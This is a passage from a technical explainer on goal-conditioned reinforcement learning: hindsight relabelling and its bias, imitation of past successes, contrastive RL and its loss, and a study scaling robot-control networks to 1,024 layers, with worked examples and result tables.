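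The paper illustrates the method with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets −1 for every move that does not produce the target. Suppose n is 4, the row starts as 0000 and the target is 1111.

| Move | Row afterwards | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
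| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

All four rewards are the same under the original goal, so they don't distinguish a good move from a bad one. Changing the goal to 0110 gives the last move a different reward from the others. After many such episodes, the network can learn to flip the bits that differ from the goal, a rule that also works for goals it has never reached.

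DQN, the older Atari agent, solved the task only for rows of up to 13 bits. Such a row has 8,192 possible states, so an agent flipping bits at random finds the target in at most about 1 in 630 episodes. With relabelling, DQN easily solved the task for up to 50 bits, where random flipping would succeed about once in 20 trillion episodes.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. An actor-critic method without relabelling learned none of these tasks. With relabelling, it learned all three almost perfectly, using networks with only three hidden layers of 64 units. Relabelling worked best when the new goals were states the arm reached later in the same episode.

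The researchers also tried a denser reward, based on the distance between the object and its target, which can carry more bits than a pass or a fail. With this reward, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggest that it discouraged exploration, since an arm that can't yet control the box loses reward when it pushes the box the wrong way. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box.

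### When luck looks like skill

Relabelling can mislead an agent when the environment involves chance. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) built a small grid with a long, safe route and a short route past a square that permanently stops the robot 75 per cent of the time. The robot learned to take the long route with ordinary Q-learning, but the short one with hindsight experience replay.

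The reason is a form of survivorship bias. Suppose the exit lies just behind the risky square, and the robot tries to cross 100 times. It gets through 25 times and then waits at the exit, and it gets stuck the other 75 times. The algorithm stores each attempt once with its original goal, the exit, and eight more times with states the robot reached afterwards as the goal. For the 25 successes, those states are also the exit, which makes 225 records of a successful crossing. For the 75 failures, the extra goals are the square where the robot got stuck, so only the 75 original records show a failure to reach the exit. Among the records with the exit as their goal, the crossing therefore appears to succeed 75 per cent of the time instead of 25.

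*ARCHER* (2018) links this error to hindsight bias in people, who tend to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Blier and Ollivier prove that the error can be severe by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and leaves it stuck there. Every use of the action reaches some goal, so relabelling makes the action look like a good way to reach that goal, and the agent learns to choose it every time. They also prove that the bias disappears if the environment involves no chance and the agent can reach any goal from any starting state. Many simulated robot tasks nearly meet these conditions, which helps explain why the method works so well on them.

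Schramm and colleagues corrected the bias by giving less weight to records that relabelling makes too common. In the example, each successful crossing would count for a ninth as much. They tested the correction on a simulated robot that throws a ball at a target, with a 50 per cent chance of wind. The robot hit the target 75 per cent of the time with the correction and 55 per cent without it. On robot-arm tasks without chance events, the correction made no difference to performance, though it needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

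### Imitating whatever worked

Hindsight experience replay makes feedback denser, but it still trains its critic by TD learning, so its targets still move. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning avoids both sparse feedback and moving targets by doing without a critic. It trains the policy to predict the action a that the agent took in state s, given a state g that it reached later. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log π(a|s, g), much as in next-token prediction.

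Ghosh and colleagues turned this into a complete learning method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent tries to reach a goal, and the algorithm relabels the episode with the states the agent actually reached, then trains the policy to imitate all the episodes so far. The improved policy then collects new episodes. Even when the agent is unskilled, its actions correctly demonstrate how to reach the states they led to.

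Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks, including pushing an object, opening a door and landing a spacecraft. It did as well as or better than hindsight experience replay and PPO on every task except the door, where PPO was slightly ahead. It was also less sensitive to its settings. They mention that GCSL worked much better with larger networks, but they used two hidden layers in the main comparison to keep it fair.

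GCSL counts an attempt as a success if the agent is at the goal when time runs out, so it doesn't favor short routes. In the bit-flipping example, it would learn from all four moves, including the two flips of bit 1 that cancelled out. In practice, though, the agents took fairly direct routes. If the environment is deterministic and the data comes from a policy that sometimes tries every action, a perfect imitator is also the best possible policy.

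Without these conditions, imitation can make a good policy worse. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, trace the problem to mixing episodes that had different goals. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples. An agent pursues goals A and B equally often and has two actions:

- Action 1 leads to A 70 per cent of the time and to B 30 per cent of the time.
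- Action 2 leads to B 40 per cent of the time and otherwise to neither goal.

The best policy is to take action 1 for A and action 2 for B. Suppose the agent already does this and makes 100 attempts at each goal. Action 2 reaches B 40 times, but action 1 also reaches B 30 times while the agent is trying to reach A. If the agent imitates these 70 episodes, it will take action 2 only 57 per cent of the time when it wants to reach B. After another round with new episodes, that share falls to 35 per cent. It keeps falling towards zero, and the agent's success rate for B falls from 40 per cent towards 30.

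A larger network would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the agent imitates its data perfectly. More data would not help either. Eysenbach and colleagues solve this by training a second policy that imitates all the actions regardless of the goal. Dividing the first policy's probabilities by the second's shows which actions are unusually common among the episodes that reached B. The algorithm then uses this ratio to adjust the policy that collected the data.

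On the tasks from the original GCSL paper, this correction improved the median result by only 3 per cent. The median improvement was 149 per cent when the researchers changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62 per cent when they made some goals much more common than others. They suspect that the original tasks happened to be easy for imitation because the actions and goals were spread so evenly.

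The problem does not arise when there is only one goal, because the agent has no episodes with other goals to mix in. This helps explain why RAFT, which trains a language model on its own correct answers, works nearly as well as GRPO. Imitating successes is still common in RL and in the later stages of language-model training, according to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026).

### How much feedback does a failed episode contain?

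Ghosh and colleagues pair each state in an episode with every later state, and count each pair, together with the action the agent took in the earlier state, as a training example. An episode with T states has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs, so an episode with 1,000 states has 499,500. A pass-or-fail reward would give the same episode a single result.

The pairs contain little information for their number because they all come from the same 1,000 states. In a maze, a move either succeeds or hits a wall, so it reveals at most one bit about the layout. A thousand moves reveal at most 1,000 bits, or about one bit for every 500 pairs. The whole layout of a 10 by 10 maze can be described in 180 bits, one for each place where an inner wall could stand. Once the moves have revealed the whole layout, more pairs can help a network work out routes but add no new information about the maze.

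Even so, up to 1,000 bits is much more than a pass-or-fail result can provide, and relabelling produces as many pairs from a failed episode as from a successful one.

How useful those pairs are depends on where the agent went. If a robot arm never touches the box, the box stays where it started. Every relabelled goal is then the box's starting position, which the arm can achieve by doing nothing. The agent therefore still needs to explore. GCSL explores only through the randomness in its policy, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. As the agent improves, its goals get harder automatically, because it reaches more distant states and then trains on those.

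### What people still have to supply

These methods need no demonstrations, but people still have to define a goal space (the set of things that can count as a goal) and a rule for determining which goal a state achieves. For the robot arm, a goal was a position of the box or puck, so the angles of the arm's joints did not matter. Someone who cared about the arm's final posture would have had to include it in the goal.

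People also have to choose the goals the agent practises on, and this choice can determine whether it learns at all. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train the arm to lift the box only by starting half the episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if they placed some of the goals on the table instead of in the air.

Hindsight experience replay also needs a test of whether a state achieves a goal, such as whether the box is within a few centimetres of its target. It uses this test to recalculate the rewards, so it still has a reward function, although a very simple one. GCSL doesn't need the test for training, because it only uses goals that the agent has already reached. The same is true of contrastive RL, which Wang and colleagues used to train their deepest networks, but contrastive RL keeps a critic.

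## How does contrastive reinforcement learning reach goals without a reward?

Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) trains its critic on a matching task. The critic gets a state and an action from a past episode, along with several candidate states, and has to pick the one the agent reached later in that episode. This takes no reward, because the stored episode contains the right answer. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a critic that does this perfectly has also learned a Q-function, so the agent can use it to choose actions.

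### From rewards to probabilities

"Later" needs an exact meaning. CRL draws a random number of moves, Δ, which is 1 with probability 1 − γ, 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, 3 with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99, Δ averages 100. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The discounted distribution of future states gives the probability that it is at g after Δ moves:

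p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)[P₁(g) + γP₂(g) + γ²P₃(g) + …]

Here Pₖ(g) is the probability that the agent is at g after exactly k moves, counting a as the first.

If every move that ends at g, including moves that stay there, earns a reward of 1 − γ, then the expected reward from move k is (1 − γ)Pₖ(g). The return multiplies this by γ once for every earlier move. Adding up these terms gives the formula above, so p(g | s, a) is the Q-value for this reward. The algorithm never calculates the reward, which appears only in the proof.

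In the maze, an agent that takes the 16-move route to the exit and stays there has a probability of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, which equals the entrance's value under the ordinary reward. An agent that ran through the exit square once and never came back would have a probability of only 0.0086. An agent therefore has to reach the goal quickly and stay there to score well.

A robot's joints can take any position, and the robot practically never reaches one exact state, so p is a probability density in this case. The argument is otherwise the same.

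### Two encoders and an actor

The critic consists of two networks. One turns a state and an action into an embedding φ(s, a), a list of 64 numbers in the original experiments. The other turns a goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. A score f(s, a, g) then measures how well the two embeddings match. Eysenbach and colleagues used the inner product, which multiplies corresponding numbers and adds up the results. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, usually used the negative distance between the embeddings:

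f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent receives a goal and acts for an episode, and the algorithm stores the states and actions.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of state–action pairs from the stored episodes. For each pair, it draws a Δ and looks up the state Δ moves later in the same episode. This future state is the pair's positive example.
3. It scores every pair in the batch against every future state in the batch. The future states that belong to other pairs serve as negative examples.
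4. It adjusts both encoders to reduce the InfoNCE loss.
5. It takes a sample of states and goals, has the actor choose an action for each, and adjusts the actor to raise the scores of those actions.

For pair i, the InfoNCE loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

where gᵢ is the pair's own future state and the sum runs over all the future states in the batch. This is the cross-entropy loss of a language model, with the future states in place of the vocabulary. The main version in the 2022 paper instead made a separate yes-or-no decision about each combination. The InfoNCE version did better on three of the paper's tasks, and later work adopted it.

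In the last step, the algorithm calculates which small change in the action would move φ(s, a) closer to ψ(g), and adjusts the actor to make that change. Most versions also give the actor a bonus for keeping some randomness. It is less clear which goals the actor should train on. Eysenbach and colleagues got the best results with random states from past experience and consistently poor results with later states from the same episode, perhaps because those goals are too easy. Bortkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless used later states from the same episode.

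CRL does not bootstrap. Once the algorithm has stored an episode, the right match for each pair never changes, so the critic needs no target network. The mix of episodes still changes as the policy improves.

The method also needs plenty of experience. JaxGCRL, software released by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, runs both the simulator and the training on a single graphics processor. It completes 10 million moves in about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than the original code.

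### A batch of four

To illustrate the loss, suppose each embedding is a single number instead of 64. Four state–action pairs have embeddings of 0, 3, 5 and 9, and their future states have embeddings of 1, 4, 7 and 8, in the same order.

| Pair | Distance to future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Probability of the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
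| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.52 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 2.08 bits |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.47 bits |

For pair 1, the scores are −1, −4, −7 and −8. Their exponentials are about 0.368, 0.018, 0.001 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.387. The right match accounts for 0.368 of this, or 95 per cent. The average loss over the four pairs is 0.79 bits, while a critic that guessed at random would have a loss of 2 bits.

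Pair 3 causes most of the loss because its embedding is closer to future 2 than to its own future, future 3. Training pulls the embedding towards future 3 and pushes it away from the other futures. If the embedding moves from 5 to 6, the probability of the right match rises to 0.57 and the pair's loss falls to 0.81 bits.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues use a symmetric version of the loss, which also compares scores down each column, training the critic to identify which pair led to that column's future state. Pairs 2 and 3 are equally close to future 2, so the critic gives the correct pair a probability of only 0.48.

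Without the minus sign in the score, the right match for pair 1 would have a probability of 0.0007, and training would push matching embeddings apart. Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign, as does the main text of the JaxGCRL paper, but this must be a misprint. The JaxGCRL paper's appendix defines the score as a negative distance, and so does *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same software.

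### What a perfect critic learns

For one state–action pair (s, a), there are N candidate states. One of them, the match, comes from p(g | s, a), and the others come from p(g), the overall distribution of future states in the stored experience. Before the candidates are examined, each has a 1/N chance of being the match.

If candidate i is the match, the probability of drawing this particular set is p(gᵢ | s, a) multiplied by p(gⱼ) for every other candidate. Dividing by the product of p(gⱼ) over all N candidates, which is the same whichever one is the match, leaves p(gᵢ | s, a)/p(gᵢ). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the match is therefore

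[p(gᵢ | s, a)/p(gᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(gⱼ | s, a)/p(gⱼ)]

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The critic's predictions have the same form, with exp f in place of each ratio, so the best possible score is

f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c(s, a)

The first term is the logarithm of the Q-value. The second does not depend on the action, so it does not affect which action scores highest. Together, they measure how much more likely the agent is to reach the goal after this action than in its experience as a whole.

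The last term, c(s, a), can be any number, so it could mislead the actor. Adding 5 to all of pair 1's scores would leave its probability of 0.95 unchanged but make its action look better for every goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps c close to the same value for all states and actions. The symmetric loss also helps, because adding 5 to one row would distort the comparisons down the columns. If c is constant, the action with the highest score is the most likely to lead to the goal.

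This critic also avoids the error that made hindsight experience replay send a robot across a square where it got stuck 75 per cent of the time. CRL samples future states from failed crossings as well as successful ones. If the robot waits at the exit after getting through, the exit makes up about a quarter of the future states that follow an attempt to cross, which matches the robot's 25 per cent chance of getting through.

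### What the limit of 9 bits means

Each of the N candidates is equally likely at first, so identifying the match gives at most log₂ N bits of information. That is 2 bits for the batch of four, 8 bits for the 256 candidates in most JaxGCRL experiments and 9 bits for 512. A pass or fail at the end of an episode gives at most 1 bit, while CRL can use a matching task for every move.

The 9-bit limit applies to each match, not to training as a whole. A critic that already predicts well learns less than 9 bits from most matches. Neighbouring moves also lead to many of the same future states, so 1,000 matches from one episode contain far less than 9,000 bits of separate information.

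Some of the bits may have nothing to do with acting well. Suppose the goal is a puck position, the puck starts each episode in a different place, and the robot arm never touches it. The critic can then find the right match just by comparing puck positions, so it could gain nearly all 9 bits without learning anything about pushing.

Even with better data, one action usually makes little difference. In the maze, a wrong turn that adds two moves lowers the exit's probability from 0.86 to 0.84, which changes the log ratio by only 0.03 bits. The actor depends on differences this small, but most of the critic's loss can come from much easier distinctions, such as telling one end of the maze from the other.

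### From C-learning to temporal distances

CRL developed from C-learning, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine introduced in 2021. C-learning also trains a critic to distinguish future states from random ones, but it uses TD learning. Its only positive example for each move is the next state, and for more distant goals it relies on the critic's own estimate at that next state.

The 2022 paper showed that C-learning is a form of contrastive learning. It also introduced a simpler method that replaces C-learning's bootstrapping with future states sampled from the same episode. This method did worse than C-learning on three tasks and better on others. A combination of the two was consistently among the best methods, so bootstrapping did no obvious harm in these experiments, which used encoders with two hidden layers.

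Eysenbach and colleagues also compared CRL with hindsight experience replay, with imitation of relabelled episodes, and with a model that predicts future states directly. Only CRL learned the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. The predictive model did best in a maze where the goal was a pair of coordinates, but fell behind CRL on a pushing task once goals had four or more dimensions. When the agent saw only camera images, CRL succeeded less than half the time at pushing and at moving the object between bins, but the other methods made no progress on either task.

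Later researchers changed how the critic measures a match. *Methods*, part of the JaxGCRL documentation, lists five kinds of score and ten kinds of loss. Some of these choices are based partly on the idea that distances between embeddings should behave like travel times. The quickest trip from A to C can't take longer than the quickest trip from A to B followed by the quickest trip from B to C. Ordinary distance obeys this rule, called the triangle inequality, but squared distance does not. For points at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from end to end is 4, while the squared distances of the two halves add up to 2.

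Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that agents did worse with squared distance, especially at staying near the goal. They cite Myers and colleagues (2024), who argued in their work on temporal distances that contrastive embeddings should obey the triangle inequality. Other researchers have built quasimetric networks, which obey the inequality but allow the trip back to be longer than the trip out. This suits a robot that can drop off a ledge but can't climb back up. No score was best on every task. Plain distance, for example, worked well for a four-legged robot but poorly for an arm pushing a puck.

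A standard CRL actor receives the goal's coordinates, but in a maze the straight line to the goal may pass through a wall. Swaminathan and colleagues instead gave the actor the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's embedding space, which can reflect the route around the wall. This change alone raised average success on six of nine tasks, including from 4 to 74 per cent on the easiest puck-pushing task. A standard actor with the same number of parameters reached only 5 per cent on that task, so the improvement came from the input. On a task where the robot has to push a block out of its way, average success fell from 46 to 20 per cent, although results varied widely between runs.

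In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue that CRL struggles with goals many moves away because of its contrastive loss. This loss, InfoNCE, pushes apart all embeddings that do not match, even those of nearly identical states, which they say distorts the distances an agent needs for planning. Their critic predicts when the agent will reach the goal by estimating, for each future move, the probability of arriving on that move if it has not arrived earlier. This is survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. An episode that ends before the agent reaches the goal is still useful for training, because it shows that reaching the goal takes at least that long.

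This method matched CRL on robot-arm tasks, and on long walking tasks its agents spent two to eight times as long at the goal as CRL's did. A critic based only on arrival time encourages a humanoid robot to lunge at the goal and fall over. The researchers corrected this by counting an arrival only if the agent stays there for several consecutive moves.

### Exploring towards one hard goal

CRL can start learning without any successes, but it needs varied experience. Researchers had usually provided this by giving the agent a range of goals, some of them easy. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead had the agent pursue the same difficult goal in every episode, although its actor still trained on many goals drawn from its past experience. They expected this to work badly, because the critic's score should be meaningless for a goal the agent has never come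 near.

The tests used three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. CRL first succeeded after roughly 3,000 to 16,000 episodes, depending on the task. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Task | Episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
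| Getting through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

Until then, a pass-or-fail reward would have been zero in every episode, yet the agents still made progress. The arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of its actions, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over, had no obvious connection to the goal. Once an agent could reach the goal reliably, it visited fewer new positions, although nobody had programmed it to explore less.

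Agents trained in different runs also found different solutions. In the block task, one agent pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and gently set it down.

Agents given a single hard goal did considerably better than CRL agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard TD method, rarely reached the goal, even with relabelling or a dense reward. Its dense reward did rise during training, so it had learned something other than how to finish the task.

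Liu and colleagues don't know why the method explores so well. They ruled out the explanation that the agent specialises in its one goal, because training the actor only on that goal made performance worse. The agent also explored much less effectively when they replaced the two encoders with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, which suggests that separate encoders help. Perhaps they place an unfamiliar goal near similar states that the agent has already reached, which gives it somewhere to head for. If the agent gets there and the goal is elsewhere, the new experience would correct the embeddings.

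The method does not always explore thoroughly. When the researchers gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck, and left a fair part of the maze unvisited. The main experiments covered only four tasks, three of them with the same kind of robot arm.

### Where the method falls short

CRL works only for goals that can be described as a single state. A robot can learn to bring a block to a shelf, but patrolling a building all night involves a series of states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues note that this rules out some applications. Their benchmark also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. In an earlier test by Eysenbach and colleagues, attaching the camera to the robot's hand, so that the puck was out of view at first, reduced success at pushing the puck from 75 per cent to about 35 per cent.

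Agents also stay at the goal less than the theory suggests they should. Even with larger networks and 300 million moves of training, the best JaxGCRL agents spent less than half of each episode at the goal on seven tasks. The humanoid flung itself at the target and then fell. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the actor does not fully maximise the critic's score.

Another weakness is that the critic evaluates the policies that collected the data, which were often pursuing other goals. Suppose that at a fork in the maze, a left turn leads directly to square A. In the stored episodes, however, the agent was usually heading for B when it turned left, and it ended up at A only 10 per cent of the time. After a right turn, it ended up at A 30 per cent of the time by a longer route. The critic will score the right turn higher for reaching A, even though an agent heading for A could get there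 every time by turning left.

The same mixing of goals can make imitation of past successes go wrong. CRL is partly protected because its actor looks for the best action instead of copying the usual one, and new episodes can correct the critic if the agent still sometimes turns left. But the proof that its policy improves requires an extra step, which discards an example if its episode would have been much more or less likely when the agent was aiming for the state it reached. The proof also assumes a perfect critic and a limited set of states and actions. In practice, discarding examples sometimes made performance worse, so Eysenbach and colleagues left this step out of their main experiments.

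CRL also does not reliably join parts of different episodes. Suppose one episode runs from A to B and another from B to C. TD learning can combine them, because the value of B for reaching C passes back to A. CRL takes each positive example from a single episode, so C is never a positive example for A and may even be a negative one. The agent can find the combined route only if the encoders happen to place A and C at a suitable distance. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on short trips in a maze, but some agents still managed longer ones, and those with deeper networks did so more often.

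## What did networks of up to 1,024 layers change?

Agents trained by contrastive RL usually had networks of two to four layers until Wang and colleagues tested much deeper ones. They kept the contrastive loss, compared networks of 4 to 64 layers on ten simulated robot tasks, and tried up to 1,024 layers in one maze. Agents with 64 layers did better than agents with 4 on every task, and some deep agents learned movements that shallow ones never learned.

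NeurIPS (2025) gave the study a Best Paper Award. The selection committee wrote that it challenges the assumption that RL provides too little information to guide the many parameters of a deep network. The study shows that some RL agents can make good use of deep networks, but these agents learned without rewards, so it leaves open whether a sparse reward alone could train such a network.

### The tasks and the networks

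The tasks come from JaxGCRL, the software that Bortkiewicz and colleagues released. In three tasks, a robot arm pushes an object or moves it to another bin. In four, a four-legged robot called the ant must get through a maze. In the last three, a humanoid walks to a target, either in the open or in a maze. The agent gets no demonstrations and does not train on rewards. Its score is the number of time steps it spends near the goal in a 1,000-step episode. It cannot score 1,000 because the robot needs time to reach the goal.

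Very deep networks are hard to train because a correction to the first layer has to pass back through all the later ones. If each layer shrank the correction by 10 per cent, about 66 per cent would remain after 4 layers and 0.1 per cent after 64. Wang and colleagues avoid this with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that enters block i, and Fᵢ is what the block computes from it. Because the network adds hᵢ unchanged to Fᵢ, a correction can travel back past the block without shrinking.

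Each block repeats three steps four times: a dense layer, layer normalisation, and an activation function called Swish. Swish multiplies each number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. Depth counts only the dense layers, so a 4-layer network has one block and a 64-layer network has 16. In most experiments the actor and both of the critic's encoders had the same depth, so a "64-layer" agent has three 64-layer networks.

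### From 4 to 64 layers

| Task | Numbers in the state | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 17 | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm Push Easy | 17 | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm Push Hard | 17 | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 29 | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 29 | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant Big Maze | 29 | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 29 | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
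| Humanoid | 268 | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 268 | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 268 | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The largest ratio, in Humanoid Big Maze, is the least informative because the 4-layer agent spent an average of only 0.06 ± 0.04 time steps near the goal. Within that uncertainty, the ratio could be anywhere from about 600 to 3,000. Even the 64-layer agent was away from the goal for 94 per cent of the episode. In all five tasks with ratios above 20, the 4-layer agent scored below 13, so the gain in time steps is a better measure of improvement. The gain was largest on Humanoid (636), followed by Arm Push Easy (454) and Ant Big Maze (380).

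Wang and colleagues observe that depth helped most on the tasks whose states contain the most numbers. With only three robots, though, it is hard to tell whether this is due to the length of the state or the difficulty of controlling the body, because the humanoid has the longest state and also has to balance on two legs.

The baseline was also weak on some tasks. In a second set of Humanoid runs, Wang and colleagues got a score of 20 from 4-layer CRL and 756 from 64-layer CRL, 39 times as much. SAC, a standard TD method, scored 330 with 4 layers, so the 64-layer CRL agent scored a little more than twice as much as SAC.

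The same set of runs gives the scores at the depths in between:

| Layers | Humanoid | Ant Big Maze | Arm Push Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 61 | 308 |
| 8 | 562 | 320 | 669 |
| 16 | 696 | 424 | 805 |
| 32 | 780 | 439 | 848 |
| 64 | 756 | 441 | 762 |

On these three tasks, doubling the depth from 4 layers to 8 produced between two thirds and four fifths of the total gain. Going from 32 layers to 64 added nothing in Ant Big Maze and seems to have lowered the other two scores slightly. Much of the improvement therefore came at depths that a few RL researchers had already used, although the harder mazes needed deeper networks.

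### Sudden jumps and new ways of moving

Scores often stayed low as the networks got deeper, then rose sharply at what Wang and colleagues call a critical depth, which was 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. According to Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, which accompanies an interview with the researchers, their first attempt at doubling the depth made performance worse. Doubling it again, with residual connections and layer normalisation, sharply improved performance in one environment.

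A small improvement in skill can produce a large jump in score, as in the shooting game StarPilot. A humanoid that falls just short of the goal area scores nothing, while one that takes two more steps and stays on its feet can score hundreds. The researchers also doubled the depth each time, so they can't tell how abrupt the change is between 4 and 8 layers.

Recordings of the robots show qualitatively different behaviour as the networks get deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid falls over or throws itself at the target, while with 16 it walks there upright. In Humanoid U-Maze, a wall blocks the way to the goal, and a 64-layer agent struggles to get around it and often collapses. At 256 layers, some agents fold forward and launch themselves over the wall, and others sit on top of it and wriggle across. Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the first goal-conditioned method to produce such behaviour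 in a humanoid.

No one instructed the agent to vault the wall. The critic scores an action only by how likely it makes reaching the goal, so it rates a route over the wall as highly as a route around it, and higher if it is quicker. Whether vaulting is a better solution depends on what the robot is for, and a real robot that vaulted might break.

### The 1,024-layer agent

Wang and colleagues tested 1,024-layer networks in only one task, Humanoid U-Maze. They compared 4, 64, 256 and 1,024 layers, and the score was still rising at 1,024. In Humanoid Big Maze they stopped at 512 layers, and performance levelled off, according to their project page. They suggest that extra depth helps in the U-Maze because flipping over a wall is an exceptionally complex movement.

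With 1,024 layers in all three networks, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training. The researchers therefore limited the actor, which chooses the robot's actions, to 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic's two encoders. They stopped at 1,024 because they ran out of compute. They expect still deeper networks to do better on the hardest tasks, but one maze with three runs per depth is weak evidence for that.

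### Deeper or wider?

Earlier researchers who enlarged RL networks mostly made them wider, because adding layers had helped little. Wang and colleagues compared both options on three tasks. They widened a 4-layer network in steps from 128 to 2,048 units per layer, and deepened a network with 256 units per layer from 4 layers to 64. Widening improved performance, but a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat the widest 4-layer network on all three tasks, by the largest margin on Humanoid.

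It did so with far fewer parameters. A dense layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, so a network with L such layers has about Ln². Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. By this count, 8 layers of 256 units have about 0.5 million weights, and 4 layers of 2,048 units have about 17 million.

Wang and colleagues write the opposite, that the number of parameters grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth. This must be a slip, because their own example contradicts it. They give about 2 million parameters for a network with 32 layers of 256 units and about 35 million for one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, but under their rule the second network would be smaller. The 35 million also looks like a result of the slip. An earlier version of the paper gave 70 million for 4 layers of 4,096 units, which is about right. Halving the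 width should have cut this to a quarter, but they seem to have halved the parameter count too. Latent Space states the rule correctly.

This comparison bears on the argument about bits and parameters, because if parameter count were what mattered, the wide network should have gained at least as much from its 17 million weights as the deep one did from half a million. More layers let a network carry out more steps of computation in sequence, which seems to be what the shallow agents lacked. All the wide networks had only 4 layers, so the experiment did not measure how much width would add to a deep network. Wang and colleagues list increasing depth, width and batch size together as an open question.

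### Which network needs the depth?

The researchers also varied the depth of the actor and the critic separately, in all 25 combinations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers. The table shows the best score they got by deepening only one of the two and leaving the other at 4 layers.

| Task | Both 4 layers | Only the actor deeper | Only the critic deeper | Both 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 13 | 22 | 32 | 680 |
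| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 349 | 145 | 441 |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 407 | 839 | 762 |

The humanoid needs both a deep actor and a deep critic. A deep critic helps little if a 4-layer actor can't turn its scores into movements, and a deep actor can't learn much that is good from a 4-layer critic. For the arm, a deeper critic was enough, and the best score with a 4-layer actor was higher than the score with 64 layers in both networks. In Ant Big Maze, the actor's depth mattered more than the critic's.

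The actor does not have to be very deep, either. A humanoid with an 8-layer actor and a 32-layer critic scored 622, close to the 680 of the full 64-layer agent. Small differences in this grid mean little, because each score comes from only a few runs. But the large differences contradict earlier studies of TD methods, in which enlarging the actor made agents worse.

### Larger batches

Wang and colleagues also tried batches of 128 to 2,048 examples on Humanoid, and found that larger batches raised the scores of deeper networks but made little difference with 4 layers. Fu and colleagues had found something similar in TD learning, where only wide critics could use large batches.

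In ordinary RL, a larger batch mainly makes each update less noisy. In contrastive RL, it also makes the matching task harder, because the other examples in the batch serve as the wrong answers. A match among 128 candidates can provide at most 7 bits of information, and a match among 2,048 at most 11. The gain could come from less noise, more information per match, or both, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

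### What keeps deep networks stable

Depth helped only when combined with certain other design choices. Without residual connections, networks did not show the sharp rise in performance beyond the critical depth. Agents did much worse without layer normalisation, or when Swish was replaced with ReLU, the usual activation function, which turns every negative number into zero.

Wang and colleagues do not explain why ReLU does worse. It may be because of dead units, which Lyle and colleagues identified as a cause of plasticity loss. Swish lets a small signal through for most negative inputs, so these units can recover.

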